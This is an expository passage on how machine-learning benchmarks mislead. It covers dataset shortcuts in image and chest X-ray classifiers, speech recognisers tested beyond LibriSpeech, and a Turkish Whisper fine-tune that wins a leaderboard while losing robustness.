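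A random split can even hide a difference that the collectors knew about. *Datasets*, a chapter of an online textbook on fairness and machine learning, describes how this happened with MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits. In the original data, the training digits came from 2,000 Census Bureau employees and the test digits from 500 high school students. MNIST's makers mixed the two groups before splitting them again, so the benchmark doesn't test whether a system trained on one group's handwriting can read the other's.

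### Training a model to tell datasets apart

Researchers can look for possible shortcuts by training a classifier to identify which dataset an image came from, then testing it on held-out images. Torralba and Efros ran this test, which they called "Name That Dataset", on 12 image collections in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (2011). If all 12 had been fair samples of the visual world, the classifier should have scored close to chance, but it did much better.

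More than a decade later, Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, tried the game on much larger and more varied collections. They took a million training images each from YFCC (photographs from Flickr), CC (web images with captions) and DataComp (images from a bulk crawl of the web). A network identified the correct source for 84.7% of new images, compared with 33.3% expected from guessing. Twenty machine-learning researchers, who could browse the training images for as long as they liked, averaged 45.4%.

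As a control, Liu and He drew three sets at random from YFCC alone. A network could memorise which set each training image belonged to, but on new images it picked the right set only about a third of the time. The high score on the real datasets therefore came from systematic differences between them.

Those differences may have nothing to do with what the pictures show. Liu and He tried to rule out traces of image processing by blurring the images, adding noise or shrinking them, and accuracy stayed between 68% and 81%. But Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, point out that the collections differ in the original sizes of their images, and resizing them all to one size leaves traces. They trained three recent networks on the same three datasets, then showed them 1,000 meaningless textures, each 100 pixels square, a size common in DataComp. The networks assigned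 75% to 83% of the textures to DataComp.

Saleknia and Sabokrou also sorted the real images into three groups by content, without using the dataset names. They used features from DINOv2, a network trained without labels, and the groups matched the datasets for only 47% of the images. They conclude that the datasets differ much less in content than the classifiers' scores suggest. The texture experiment is good evidence that current networks pick up resizing traces. The grouping result is less decisive, because automatic grouping follows the largest differences between pictures, such as animals versus buildings, and can miss a smaller difference between datasets.

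Dataset classification can show that a cue exists, but it doesn't show that a system trained for another task uses that cue. The cue becomes dangerous when the source of an image also predicts its label. Accuracy can also fall when two datasets are hard to tell apart, as it did on the new CIFAR-10 test set, which Recht and colleagues' network could barely distinguish from the old one.

### Training on one dataset and testing on the others

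Cross-dataset training shows whether differences between datasets affect performance. Researchers train the same kind of model on each dataset and test every model on all of them. Torralba and Efros complained that other researchers made almost no effort to do this. In their own tests, models did well on the dataset they had trained on and poorly on others.

Liu and He repeated the comparison with six large collections. These have no labels in common, so the networks learned to match two altered copies of the same picture, and were scored by their loss, a measure of error. On every dataset, the network trained on that dataset did best. On YFCC, for example, the network trained on YFCC had a loss of 1.76, against 2.33 for one trained on LAION, another web collection. The gap almost vanished between LAION and DataComp, which come from the same web crawl. A network trained on an equal mixture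 of all six, with no more images in total, had the lowest average loss.

Such a gap can have causes other than shortcuts. One dataset may lack subjects that are common in another, or its makers may have used different rules for the same label. The comparison can also miss a shortcut that all the datasets share.

### Holding out a whole hospital

In medicine, the natural way to run this test is to train without any scans from one hospital. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues did this in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), using 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the system gives a randomly chosen scan with pneumonia a higher score than a randomly chosen scan without it. Guessing gives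 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Training data | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both together | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on their combined test set, but only 0.733 and 0.805 on the two hospitals separately. The combined figure was higher because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai scans were labelled as pneumonia, against 1.2% of the NIH scans. About 91% of all the pneumonia scans came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the other scans came from NIH. A program that uses only the hospital, giving every Mount Sinai scan the same score and every NIH scan a lower one, has an AUC equal to the average of those two shares, or about 0.86. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for such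 a program on the test scans.

Another network identified the hospital correctly for more than 99.9% of the scans from both places, so a network can easily learn this rule. To test whether the pneumonia networks exploited it, the researchers built training sets that differed only in how strongly the hospital predicted the disease. Each set had 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. When both hospitals had the same rate, the AUC was 0.739 on new patients from those hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on new patients from the same two hospitals but fell to 0.641 in Indiana. This is much stronger evidence of a shortcut than a lower score at a new hospital, because the researchers changed only the link between hospital and disease.

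The Indiana data included only 39 pneumonia scans, so the scores there are uncertain. For the network trained on both hospitals, the 95% interval runs from 0.745 to 0.885. That network still had the highest Indiana score of the three in the table, so pooling data from several hospitals may well have helped, even though the 0.931 score was misleading.

Developers of early COVID-19 detectors took all their positive scans from one collection and all their negative ones from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee copied this design in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020), taking the positive scans mostly from figures in scientific papers and the negative ones from NIH. Janizek told the University of Washington's Allen School (2021) that this "worst-case confounding" lets a system learn to recognise datasets instead of disease.

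DeGrave and colleagues report that the resulting networks had an AUC of 0.992 on held-out scans from the same collections but 0.76 on scans from hospitals in Valencia, losing about half of their advantage over guessing. Networks trained on the Valencia scans fell from 0.995 on held-out Valencia scans to 0.70 on the original collections, even though the positive and negative Valencia scans came from one region. Simpler models showed a similar gap. The gap also remained when the researchers counted a Valencia scan as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of the disease, so a difference in labelling rules was probably not the main cause.

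Testing a system at a new hospital can't reveal a shortcut that also works there. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals, and that either could be linked to COVID-19 at both the original and new hospitals. They conclude that genuine signs of the disease accounted for only a minority of the networks' performance. The evidence for this conclusion is weaker, because it shows that these cues were available at the new hospitals but not how much they contributed to the score.

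Shortcuts can also arise inside a single hospital. Zech and colleagues found that a network could tell whether a portable scan came from Mount Sinai's emergency department or its wards, with no errors in 6,254 scans. The emergency department and the wards used scanners from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The researchers noticed the difference in the images only when they looked through them by hand.

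More recent work suggests that the problem persists. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, tested a COVID-19 model on two sets of X-rays from one institution. Its AUC was 0.76 on the set used to develop it and 0.67 on a set from almost a year later. The drop alone doesn't prove that the model relied on a shortcut, because the patients and the virus had also changed. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) reviews earlier findings that shortcut learning is not limited to COVID-19 or to particular network designs, and that adding data doesn't necessarily cure it. None of this work measures how often the medical systems that hospitals now use rely on shortcuts.

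### Removing or swapping the suspected feature

A more direct test is to change one feature, leave the rest of the image alone, and see whether the output changes. To find candidate features, DeGrave and colleagues made saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most affect a network's output. They also trained generative networks to make negative scans look positive and positive scans look negative, then looked at what had changed. Both methods highlighted partly the lungs, but also the image borders and the markers that label the left or right side of the body.

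The researchers then swapped the markers between a positive and a negative scan. Before the swap, the network estimated the probability that the negative scan showed COVID-19 at about one in a million. With the marker from the positive scan, the estimate rose to about 50%. Pasting anything into an image might disturb a network, so they also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Only about four raised the output more than the marker did. In the positive scan, the new marker lowered the estimated probability only to about 99%, so the network was evidently also using other features.

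Removing one cue may leave many others. When Zech and colleagues divided NIH scans into 49 regions, the network could identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty from any one of about 36 regions, on average, so covering the marker would not hide where a scan came from. Saleknia and Sabokrou shrank every image to 112 pixels across and enlarged it again to disrupt the resizing traces. Accuracy at naming the dataset fell from about 85% to about 70%, still twice the chance level. Shrinking also destroys real detail, so it is unclear how much of the fall came from disrupting the traces.

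Researchers can also test a dataset for a particular cue before anyone trains a diagnostic system on it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) describes networks built to respond to a single property, such as sharpness or contrast. If such a network can separate positive from negative scans, the property is a possible shortcut. The method found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, which computer scientists assembled, but found neither in three datasets that medical professionals curated. Like swapping, it can find only the cues that somebody thought to test.

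### Comparing retrained copies

If every cow in a dataset stood on grass and every camel on sand, a classifier could score 100% using only the animal's shape or only the background. Nothing in the data would favour either cue, so chance details of training might decide which one the classifier used. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified when it can produce many models that score equally well on the usual test but behave differently elsewhere.

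To check for this, the researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet that differed only in their random seed, the number that determines chance details such as the starting values. They then compared the spread of scores on the ordinary test with the spread on ObjectNet and on the most strongly distorted images in ImageNet-C.

| Test | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between copies (points) |
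|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9% | 0.1 |
| Pixelated images | 19.7% | 2.4 |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 |

On pixelated images, two randomly chosen copies differed by nearly three points on average, and their ImageNet scores were not useful for predicting which was better. Larger models had the same problem. Thirty copies of a network first trained on about 300 million images varied by 0.1 points on ImageNet but by 1.9 on images with changed contrast.

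The researchers also retrained a system that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The scores of ten copies varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test. Only 287 images came from the new camera, but a statistical test suggested that the small sample didn't explain the extra variation (p = 0.007). A hospital that tests one copy and installs another can't assume that the two will perform alike, even if they have the same benchmark score.

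Comparing retrained copies can't detect a shortcut that every copy uses. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin cancer classifier that relied on the ink doctors draw around suspicious spots. The ink may reflect things the doctor knew that the photograph doesn't show, so the most accurate model on that data has to use it. Retraining would probably produce the same fault each time. The check also requires access to the training data and enough computing power to repeat the training, which few buyers have.

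### When the cue is legitimate evidence

One objection to all these tests is that a feature can be useful evidence even if it isn't a sign of disease. DeGrave gave the Allen School the example of a system that infers from an X-ray that a patient is elderly and raises its estimate of the chance of COVID-19 because the disease is more common in older people. He said this shortcut is "not wrong per se", but that a doctor would not expect it. Similarly, a Mount Sinai scan in the pneumonia study was more likely to be labelled as pneumonia than an NIH scan. A system that served only those two hospitals would rank their combined patients better if it took the hospital into account, as long as the rates stayed the same.

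Whether a cue is acceptable depends partly on whether it will be there when the system is needed. The ink around a skin lesion won't help if the system is used before a doctor has examined the patient. Zech and colleagues give the example of chest tubes, which doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. A system that detects the tube could score well at every hospital and still miss the untreated patients in an emergency department.

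A cue can also be reliable and present but add nothing to what the doctor already knows. Suppose a doctor puts a patient's chance of pneumonia at 10%, then raises it to 25% because the patient is too ill to leave the ward. That triples the odds, from 1:9 to 1:3. The system then gives a high score only because the scan came from a portable machine, which was used because the patient couldn't leave the ward. If the doctor treats the score as new evidence of the same strength, the odds triple again to 1:1, or 50%, even though the score adds no information about the patient's lungs.

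The dispute is easier to settle if the developer states the intended use before testing. For benchmarks generally, Freiesleben and Zezulka recommend first defining the conclusion that the score should support, then listing the conditions that conclusion requires. If the purpose is to recognise pneumonia from the lungs, a simple check is to score the system separately on each hospital's scans, because a cue shared by every scan from a hospital can't help to rank them. For the network trained on both hospitals, the relevant figures are therefore 0.733 and 0.805, not 0.931.

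## Testing speech recognisers beyond their benchmark

For years, the standard benchmark for speech recognisers was LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings. It has 960 hours of speech for training and two test sets of a little over five hours each, one "clean" and one harder. In 2015, a system called Deep Speech 2 had a word error rate (WER) of 5.3% on the clean set, slightly better than the 5.8% its developers reported for people. By 2022, the best system had a WER of 1.4%. Yet *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) points out that recognisers trained on LibriSpeech still made far more errors than people did on other recordings.

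They suspect that the two scores measured different abilities. The people had never practised on LibriSpeech, so their score showed how well they coped with unfamiliar recordings. The machines were tested only on more of the same kind of reading, after training on hundreds of hours of it. Audiobooks are also easy to transcribe because one person reads complete sentences from a script, close to a microphone, while people on the telephone interrupt each other and abandon sentences halfway.

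### One model design, five training sets

Likhomanenko, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Evaluation in ASR*, measured how far automatic speech recognition (ASR) results carried over from one dataset to another. The Facebook team trained the same network design on each of five public datasets and then on all five together. They tested every model on every dataset and on Facebook's own collection of social media videos, which none of these models had trained on. The table gives the WER for most of the models, without the separate language model that recognisers of the time often used to correct their output.

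| Training data | LibriSpeech clean | TED talks | Common Voice (volunteers reading) | Switchboard (telephone) | Noisy videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech | 2.7% | 13.0% | 29.9% | 27.6% | 37.6% |
| TED talks | 12.4% | 7.9% | 36.7% | 23.6% | 32.0% |
| Common Voice | 36.3% | 47.0% | 15.4% | 46.9% | 70.5% |
| Telephone calls | 14.4% | 12.4% | 50.7% | 6.9% | 33.8% |
| All five datasets | 2.5% | 5.7% | 13.2% | 5.8% | 22.4% |

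The model trained on LibriSpeech made about ten times as many errors on telephone calls as on audiobooks. It also made more errors on Common Voice, even though that speech is read aloud too, because the volunteers record themselves on whatever equipment they have.

The model trained on LibriSpeech's audiobooks and the model trained on a combination of datasets were only 0.2 points apart on LibriSpeech's clean set, but almost 22 points apart on telephone calls. The combined model had an advantage on the calls because it had trained on telephone calls. The videos are a fairer test because they were new to both models, and the gap there was still 15 points. Some of that gap must come from the amount of training data, since the combined model had about 4,500 hours and the LibriSpeech model had 960.

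Likhomanenko and colleagues also asked which public test set best predicted a model's WER on the videos. WER on TED talks was the best predictor, accounting for about 90% of the variation between models. When they fitted several test sets at once, LibriSpeech's clean set and a set of read newspaper articles got no weight. The analysis included only a handful of models, and most had an advantage on the one test set that matched their training data, so the exact order of the predictors means little. But it was already clear by then that a low WER on LibriSpeech was a poor guide to performance on noisy video.

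Further training on one hour of the videos cut the combined model's WER on the noisy ones from 22.4% to 19.2%, about the same as the 19.1% of a model trained on 5,000 hours of them.

### Two models with the same LibriSpeech score

The best-known comparison came a year later, with OpenAI's release of Whisper. Radford and colleagues trained it on 680,000 hours of audio from the internet and whatever transcripts came with it. They didn't use the training part of any benchmark they tested it on. They then compared it with the LibriSpeech-trained model whose score on the clean set was closest to Whisper's, a version of Facebook's earlier wav2vec 2.0. Both had a WER of 2.7%.

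| Test set | wav2vec 2.0 | Whisper | Fewer errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech clean | 2.7% | 2.7% | 0% |
| LibriSpeech other | 6.2% | 5.2% | 16% |
| Wall Street Journal (read news) | 7.7% | 3.9% | 49% |
| Switchboard (telephone) | 28.3% | 13.8% | 51% |
| CHiME-6 (conversation at home, distant microphones) | 65.8% | 25.5% | 61% |
| Common Voice (volunteers reading) | 29.9% | 9.0% | 70% |
| Average of all 13 sets except LibriSpeech clean | 29.3% | 12.8% | 55.2% |

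The 55.2% is the average of the 13 separate reductions. On the measure of effective robustness described earlier, Whisper was far above the line that LibriSpeech-trained models followed. Its smallest version had a WER of 6.7% on the clean set, which was poor by 2022 standards, but it roughly matched the best LibriSpeech-trained model on the other datasets.

Whisper had one advantage in the scoring. WER counts "ten" in place of "10" as an error, so researchers usually convert both transcripts to a common style before comparing them. Radford and colleagues built their converter by looking for harmless differences that had raised Whisper's WER, and on several datasets it cut the WER by up to half. They warn that the converter could favour Whisper's style. But they applied it to both models, and a difference in style is unlikely to explain most of a gap like the one on CHiME-6.

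The comparison also doesn't show that Whisper can handle kinds of speech that were absent from its training data. Whisper was trained on a large part of the web, which probably included telephone calls, accents and recordings from bad microphones, just as CLIP's training data probably included drawings. This hardly matters to somebody choosing a recogniser, because those are the kinds of recordings it will be used on. Researchers who want to know how a model performs on new kinds of speech need a different test.

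### What current systems get wrong

Researchers now usually average error rates across several kinds of speech. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a leaderboard that averages WER across eight English test sets, including meetings, company earnings calls and parliamentary speeches. In October 2025, the best of its 64 models had an average WER of 5.63%. A wav2vec 2.0 model trained on LibriSpeech came 52nd, with 14.4%.

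An average of 5.63% still hides large differences between conditions. *FFASR* (Saini, Bezzam and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of distance and noise by placing the same recordings in simulated rooms. Fifteen people read sentences in an echo-free chamber, and software added the acoustics of 14 furnished rooms and various background sounds. The table gives results for 15 leading systems.

| Condition | Average WER | Best system | Worst system |
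|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the microphone, no noise | 4.4% | 3.8% | 5.4% |
| Across a room, weak noise | 10.1% | 6.7% | 15.1% |
| Across a room, moderate noise | 20.5% | 13.9% | 29.5% |
| Across a room, strong noise | 41.3% | 28.4% | 57.0% |

When the speaker was close to the microphone, the word error rates (WER) of the best and worst systems differed by only 1.6 points, so a buyer might reasonably have chosen between them on price. In strong noise, the gap was almost 29 points. The rooms were simulated, but the team also recorded the acoustics of a real office furnished in three different ways and built a simulated copy of each. The average WER was 29.0% with the real acoustics and 27.7% with the simulated ones, which is close enough to take the simulated results seriously, at least for rooms like that office.

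Accents affect accuracy less than strong noise does, but still considerably. For *AppTek Call-Center Dialogues*, Beck, Beranek and colleagues (2026) recorded 129 hours of role-played customer service calls in 14 varieties of English. The recordings were new, so no model could have trained on them. Averaged over 12 open models, the word error rate was 6.2% for Australian speakers, 7.1% for general American ones, 14.1% for Scottish ones and 14.8% for Singaporean ones. The best model's error rate ranged from 4.7% to 11.1% across accents. Each accent had only 10 to 16 speakers, so individual voices and microphones may explain part of these gaps.

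*RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (Ayllon, Baird and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap with different recordings. The team, at the voice company Hume AI, tested about 40 systems, including commercial ones. The ten best had a WER of 4.4% to 7.0% for native speakers and 6.6% to 13.0% for speakers from places such as India, Nigeria and the Philippines, where English is widely used as a second language. For speech over music, the ten best had a WER of 2.6% to 4.0%, but over noise such as traffic or a crowd it was 12.5% to 19.5%. A test that combined the two as "background sound" would be of little use for predicting how well a system would work in a noisy restaurant.

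The ranking of the systems also changed. ElevenLabs Scribe had the lowest WER on accented speech, emotional speech and speech with background sound, but came third on conversation, behind Qwen3-ASR and Google's Chirp 3. The top three were within one percentage point of each other, and the conversations came from just over 20 recording sessions, so this is modest evidence that conversation needs a different system. The range across all the systems is more informative, with WERs on conversation running from 6.45% for the best system to 31.54% for the worst, and a median of 9.64%.

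*GigaSpeechBench* (2026) also reports that systems with almost perfect scores on standard test sets did substantially worse on everyday recordings of less widely supported languages and of Chinese dialects. *A Nepali-Accented English Evaluation Dataset for Automatic Speech Recognition* (Dahal and Dahal, 2026) reports that the larger version of Whisper had a word error rate of about 38% on speech from 57 Nepali speakers, compared with 3% on LibriSpeech. The LibriSpeech figure comes from the model's published description, not from a test under the same conditions, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference is due to accent.

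A recogniser can also fail because of the software around it. Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Word Error Rate*, streamed dictated messages to 11 systems. Zoom Scribe and OpenAI's GPT-Live-Transcribe had word error rates of 7.4% and 7.3% on quiet English, but 34.7% and 8.8% on whispered English. Zoom's extra errors were nearly all missing words. Only one person recorded these messages, 16 of them in a whisper, so the team repeated the test on a public collection of recordings from 107 speakers. The four systems that had dropped many whispered words did so again.

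Outsiders can't tell whether Zoom's model failed to recognise the whispers or whether another program discarded them first. Mansoor and colleagues could check this for the open models they ran themselves. Many recognisers rely on a small detector that decides which parts of the audio contain speech. When the team used one to remove apparent silence before passing the audio to Whisper, the WER on whispered messages rose from 10.1% to 51.4%. Beck and colleagues found that the way they split long calls had a similar effect. One version of Whisper had a WER of 10.7% when people marked the segment boundaries and 42.9% when software cut the audio every 30 seconds. A model's published score is therefore a poor guide to a product built on it, unless the test used the same detector and splitting method as the product.

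### A matched test for recognisers that also watch the speaker

None of these tests can separate the effect of a new kind of speech from that of tuning to an old test set. In *Assessing True Generalisability of Audio-Visual Speech Recognisers*, Lin, Petridis and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two for systems that use both the sound and the speaker's lip movements. Researchers in this field rely almost entirely on one benchmark, LRS3, whose clips come from TED and TEDx talks. Its test set is only 0.9 hours long, and the best systems now have a WER below 1% on it.

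Earlier researchers had built a new test set for lip-reading by repeating LRS3's procedure, but without sound. Lin and colleagues built a matched test set instead, choosing clips from MultiVSR, a much larger collection of YouTube videos, so that they resembled the LRS3 clips in seven ways:

1. They used software to estimate each speaker's age, gender and skin tone, how far the head was turned, the level of background noise, the length of the clip and the number of words per second. Head position needed two numbers, an average and a measure of variation, so each clip had eight in all.
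2. They multiplied each number by a weight, between 40 and 100, to control how much it counted.
3. For each LRS3 test clip, they found the five MultiVSR clips with the smallest distance from it.
4. They picked one of the five at random, and repeated this step to make five versions of the new test set.

With $u_i$ and $v_i$ for the eight numbers of two clips and $w_i$ for the weights, the distance is

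$$d(u,v) = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{8} \big(w_i u_i - w_i v_i\big)^2}$$

The researchers adjusted the weights by hand until plots of the seven factors looked alike for the two sets. They then ran five existing systems on both.

| System | WER on LRS3 | Rank | WER on the matched set | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-AVSR | 0.77% | 1 | 16.5% | 2 |
| Whisper-Flamingo | 0.86% | 2 | 18.6% | 3 |
| Auto-AVSR | 0.95% | 3 | 14.0% | 1 |
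| USR | 1.10% | 4 | 21.5% | 4 |
| AV-HuBERT | 1.50% | 5 | 23.5% | 5 |

On a set ten times as large, the systems ranked in the same order and had slightly lower error rates, ranging from 12.9% to 21.2%, so the drop in performance was not due to the particular clips the procedure picked. A system's LRS3 score is therefore not a good reason to use it on ordinary YouTube videos.

Lin and colleagues go further and conclude that the systems have adaptively overfitted to LRS3, but their evidence doesn't establish this. The new clips match the old ones in seven measured ways but come from a different source. TED speakers rehearse their talks and wear good microphones, while a YouTube speaker of the same age, with the same measured noise level, may be chatting in an unfamiliar accent. Lin and colleagues list accent, speaking style and objects that hide the mouth among the things they didn't match.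 In the Kaggle competitions, repeated use of a test set usually inflated accuracy by less than a point, so it is unlikely to explain most of the 13 to 22 point difference here.

Matching on imprecise measurements made ImageNetV2 harder than its makers intended, and the same thing could have happened here. A YouTube clip may be noisier than a TED talk with the same estimated noise level. Running the same software again would give the same estimate, so a proper check would need a different tool or human judges. But another of the team's experiments suggests that this problem is small. When they stopped matching on noise, all five error rates fell, by between 2% and 13% of their values. The results for age, gender, skin tone and head position were similar. If dropping a factor makes so little difference, small errors in measuring it can't explain much of the drop in performance.

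The transcripts are another weakness because they came from a version of Whisper rather than human transcribers. Lin and colleagues checked one hour by hand and found a WER of 2.3%. This is too low to explain error rates of 14% or more, but it is higher than any of the five systems' WERs on LRS3. Even a perfect system would probably have had a WER of about 2% on the new set. Two of the five systems contain Whisper, and a third, Auto-AVSR, trained partly on transcripts that Whisper made, so all three may share some of Whisper's mistakes and score better as a result. Auto-AVSR also trained on clips from the same YouTube videos that supplied MultiVSR, which may be why it moved from third place to first.

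### What the slope, the clip length and the vocabulary add

Lin and colleagues fitted a line to the five results:

$$\text{new WER} = 10.4 \times \text{LRS3 WER} + 8.1$$

The paper compares the slope of 10.4 with slopes of between 1 and 2 in earlier replications, and treats the difference as a sign that these systems are unusually fragile. But five points are too few to estimate the slope precisely, and an ordinary regression on the published scores gives a 95% interval of roughly −5 to 26. The LRS3 test set probably has about 10,000 words, so the difference between the lowest error rate, 0.77%, and the highest, 1.50%, is only about 70 errors.

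As in the image replications, a slope above one is the opposite of what growing adaptive overfitting would produce. The slope here is so steep mostly because it compares error rates near 1%, which have little room to differ, with rates near 20%. Treating 100% minus the WER as an accuracy and putting both sets of scores on the probit scale from the discussion of accuracy on the line reduces the slope to about 1.1. The fall in performance is large on either scale.

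Clip length had a much stronger effect than the other six factors. LRS3 test clips last at most seven seconds. When the team stopped matching on length and allowed clips of up to 20 seconds, Whisper-Flamingo's WER fell from 18.6% to 9.9%, and three of the other systems improved by 24% to 36%. On matched clips under three seconds, Whisper-Flamingo's WER was 22.4%, compared with 8.3% on those of three to seven seconds. Longer clips give a system more context for guessing an unclear word.

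Lin and colleagues' reading of this as "temporal overfitting" to LRS3's short clips is hard to accept, because most of the systems did better on clips longer than any in the LRS3 test set. Length also can't explain the difference in results between the two sets, since the researchers had matched them on it. The exception is Llama-AVSR, which was clearly built around the format of its benchmark. Its developers had limited its output to 32 tokens, which was enough for LRS3's short clips but cut off longer sentences. When Lin and colleagues raised the limit, the system began producing words that weren't spoken.

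The way the team made the clips may also have raised the error rate on short ones. They cut long videos into sentences at the punctuation marks in the machine-made transcripts. If a cut came slightly late, the clip would include a word from the next sentence, and correctly transcribing that word would count as an error. One extra word raises the error rate far more in a clip of six words than in one of thirty. Added words were the most common error for AV-HuBERT, USR and Whisper-Flamingo, at 11% to 13% of the reference words. Bad cuts can't be the whole explanation, because Auto-AVSR added only 5% on the same clips. Listening to a few hundred clips would show how much the bad cuts contributed.

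To examine the effect of vocabulary, the team divided the words in the new set into those that also occur in the LRS3 test set and those that don't. All five systems did worse on the second group, by 3 to 11 points, but those words are also rarer in ordinary English, so tuning may not explain the gap. Even on the shared words, error rates were between 8.5% and 19.0%, compared with about 1% on LRS3, so unfamiliar words can't be the main cause of the fall in performance. These figures need some caution because the results for Whisper-Flamingo appear inconsistent. The team reports that wrong and missing words together made up only 5.9% of the total, but gives error rates of 14.8% and 17.8% for the two groups, which together contain every word.

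Three of the systems did slightly better on the matched set with sound alone than with sound and video, a result worth checking on other data. Llama-AVSR, for example, had a WER of 15.3% without the video and 16.5% with it. Adding video had made almost no difference to these systems on LRS3, so developers had little warning from the benchmark that it might not help elsewhere.

### Winning a leaderboard and losing to the original model

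Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen dataset, can narrow the range of speech that a broadly capable recogniser handles well. In *Winning the Leaderboard, Losing the Distribution*, Gündüz (2026) describes fine-tuning Whisper turbo, a smaller, faster version of Whisper, on 997 hours of Turkish speech for a public leaderboard. He assembled the recordings, more than half of which were podcasts, to resemble the leaderboard's public test sets.

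The leaderboard's maintainer ran the model and also scored it on two test sets that entrants can't see. The table compares it with turbo and with the larger standard version of Whisper, neither of which had any extra training.

| Test set | Fine-tuned turbo | Original turbo | Original large Whisper |
|---|---|---|---|
| MediaSpeech (public; media channels) | 9.02% | 12.17% | 11.93% |
| Common Voice (public; volunteers reading) | 8.73% | not given | 9.53% |
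| TurkishVoice (public; computer-generated news) | 11.92% | 11.54% | 10.67% |
| Medical speech (private) | 6.05% | 6.18% | 6.03% |
| Noisy everyday recordings (private) | 12.82% | 11.87% | 11.35% |

The fine-tuned model came first on MediaSpeech, on Common Voice and on the overall average. On the noisy private set it came fourth, behind three untuned versions of Whisper. Its error rate there was 12.82%, against 11.35% for the large version, partly because of the difference in size. Comparing it with the turbo version isolates the effect of the extra training, which lowered the error rate by 3.15 percentage points on MediaSpeech but raised it by 0.95 on the noisy recordings.

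For some users that is a good trade. Suppose a share $p$ of somebody's audio resembles MediaSpeech and the rest resembles the noisy recordings, with equally many words per hour. Fine-tuning then changes the WER by

$$-3.15\,p + 0.95\,(1-p)$$

which is negative when $p$ is above about 23%. A company that captions television news should take the fine-tuned model. One that transcribes calls from the street should keep the original, even though the leaderboard puts it lower.

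### Why the in-house check missed it

Gündüz had tried to guard against this while preparing a second entry by building a check with 120 clips for each of three kinds of speech. To stand in for the noisy private set, he took clips from a pool of broadcast recordings that also supplied training data. On these clips, fine-tuning appeared to have made the model more robust. A newer fine-tuned model with more varied training had a WER of 7.52%, compared with 7.79% for the original large Whisper and 8.00% for turbo.

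The model had not seen these clips before, but it had seen recordings of the same kind. In the formula above, this check had $p$ close to 1, so it could measure the gain from fine-tuning but almost none of the loss. Adding clips from the same pool would only measure the gain more precisely. Gündüz later saw a similar result with a check of 4,181 clips, on which a fine-tuned model beat the original by more than three points, though it did not beat the original on a test from another source. In the same way, the pneumonia detectors' scores on new scans from the same two hospitals were little guide to their performance at a third.

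Gündüz concludes that at least one of the datasets used to choose a model should come from an independent source. Different people should have collected and transcribed the recordings, from speakers and places that supplied none of the training data. Holding back some clips from training is not enough. His experiment didn't vary the source of the data while holding everything else fixed, so it doesn't prove that a shared source made the check misleading, but the rule is an easy precaution. The comparison should also include the original model, because an entrant who compares a new version only with earlier fine-tuned versions can't see when all of them perform worse than the model they started from.

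### A test from another team

Gündüz treats the result on the private recordings as a warning, not proof, because outsiders cannot inspect them. The stronger evidence comes from a test that another group at his university had built. The group took 100 utterances from the Turkish part of FLEURS, a public collection of people reading Wikipedia sentences, and made 20 versions of each: the original, three with different levels of background noise, four with different levels of compression, and 12 that each combined a noise level with a compression level.

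| Model | Original recordings | With noise | Compressed | Both | All 20 versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original turbo | 6.55% | 9.12% | 7.11% | 13.01% | 10.92% |
| Newer model, most varied training | 7.43% | 10.66% | 8.30% | 14.35% | 12.24% |
| Leaderboard entry | 9.18% | 12.03% | 9.36% | 15.59% | 13.49% |
| Model tuned further to the leaderboard | 10.58% | 14.33% | 11.04% | 17.31% | 15.27% |

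The original turbo beat all five fine-tuned models that Gündüz tested, including two not shown here, in every group of conditions. Across all 20 versions, the newer model that had passed the in-house check was 1.32 points worse than turbo, with a 95% interval of 0.19 to 2.69. The leaderboard entry was 2.56 points worse, and the model tuned hardest to the leaderboard was 4.35 points worse. The leaderboard entry even had an advantage, because its training data included about eight hours of FLEURS recordings and Gündüz had used other FLEURS recordings to decide when to stop training.

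Gündüz calls the effect "acoustic narrowing", meaning that fine-tuning shrinks the range of sound conditions a model handles well. The table only partly supports the name. The leaderboard entry was 2.6 points worse than turbo on the original recordings, 2.9 points worse with noise and 2.3 points worse with compression. If fine-tuning had mainly damaged the model's handling of poor audio, the gap should have grown as the sound got worse. Instead, the model seems to have become worse at this kind of speech in general, perhaps because the sentences are long and formal. Gündüz accepts that his experiments don't separate the effects of sound from those of topic and speaking style.

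The test has only 100 utterances, all read aloud, so it provides little evidence about how the recognisers handle conversation. But it makes it hard to dismiss the private result as a quirk of one hidden dataset.

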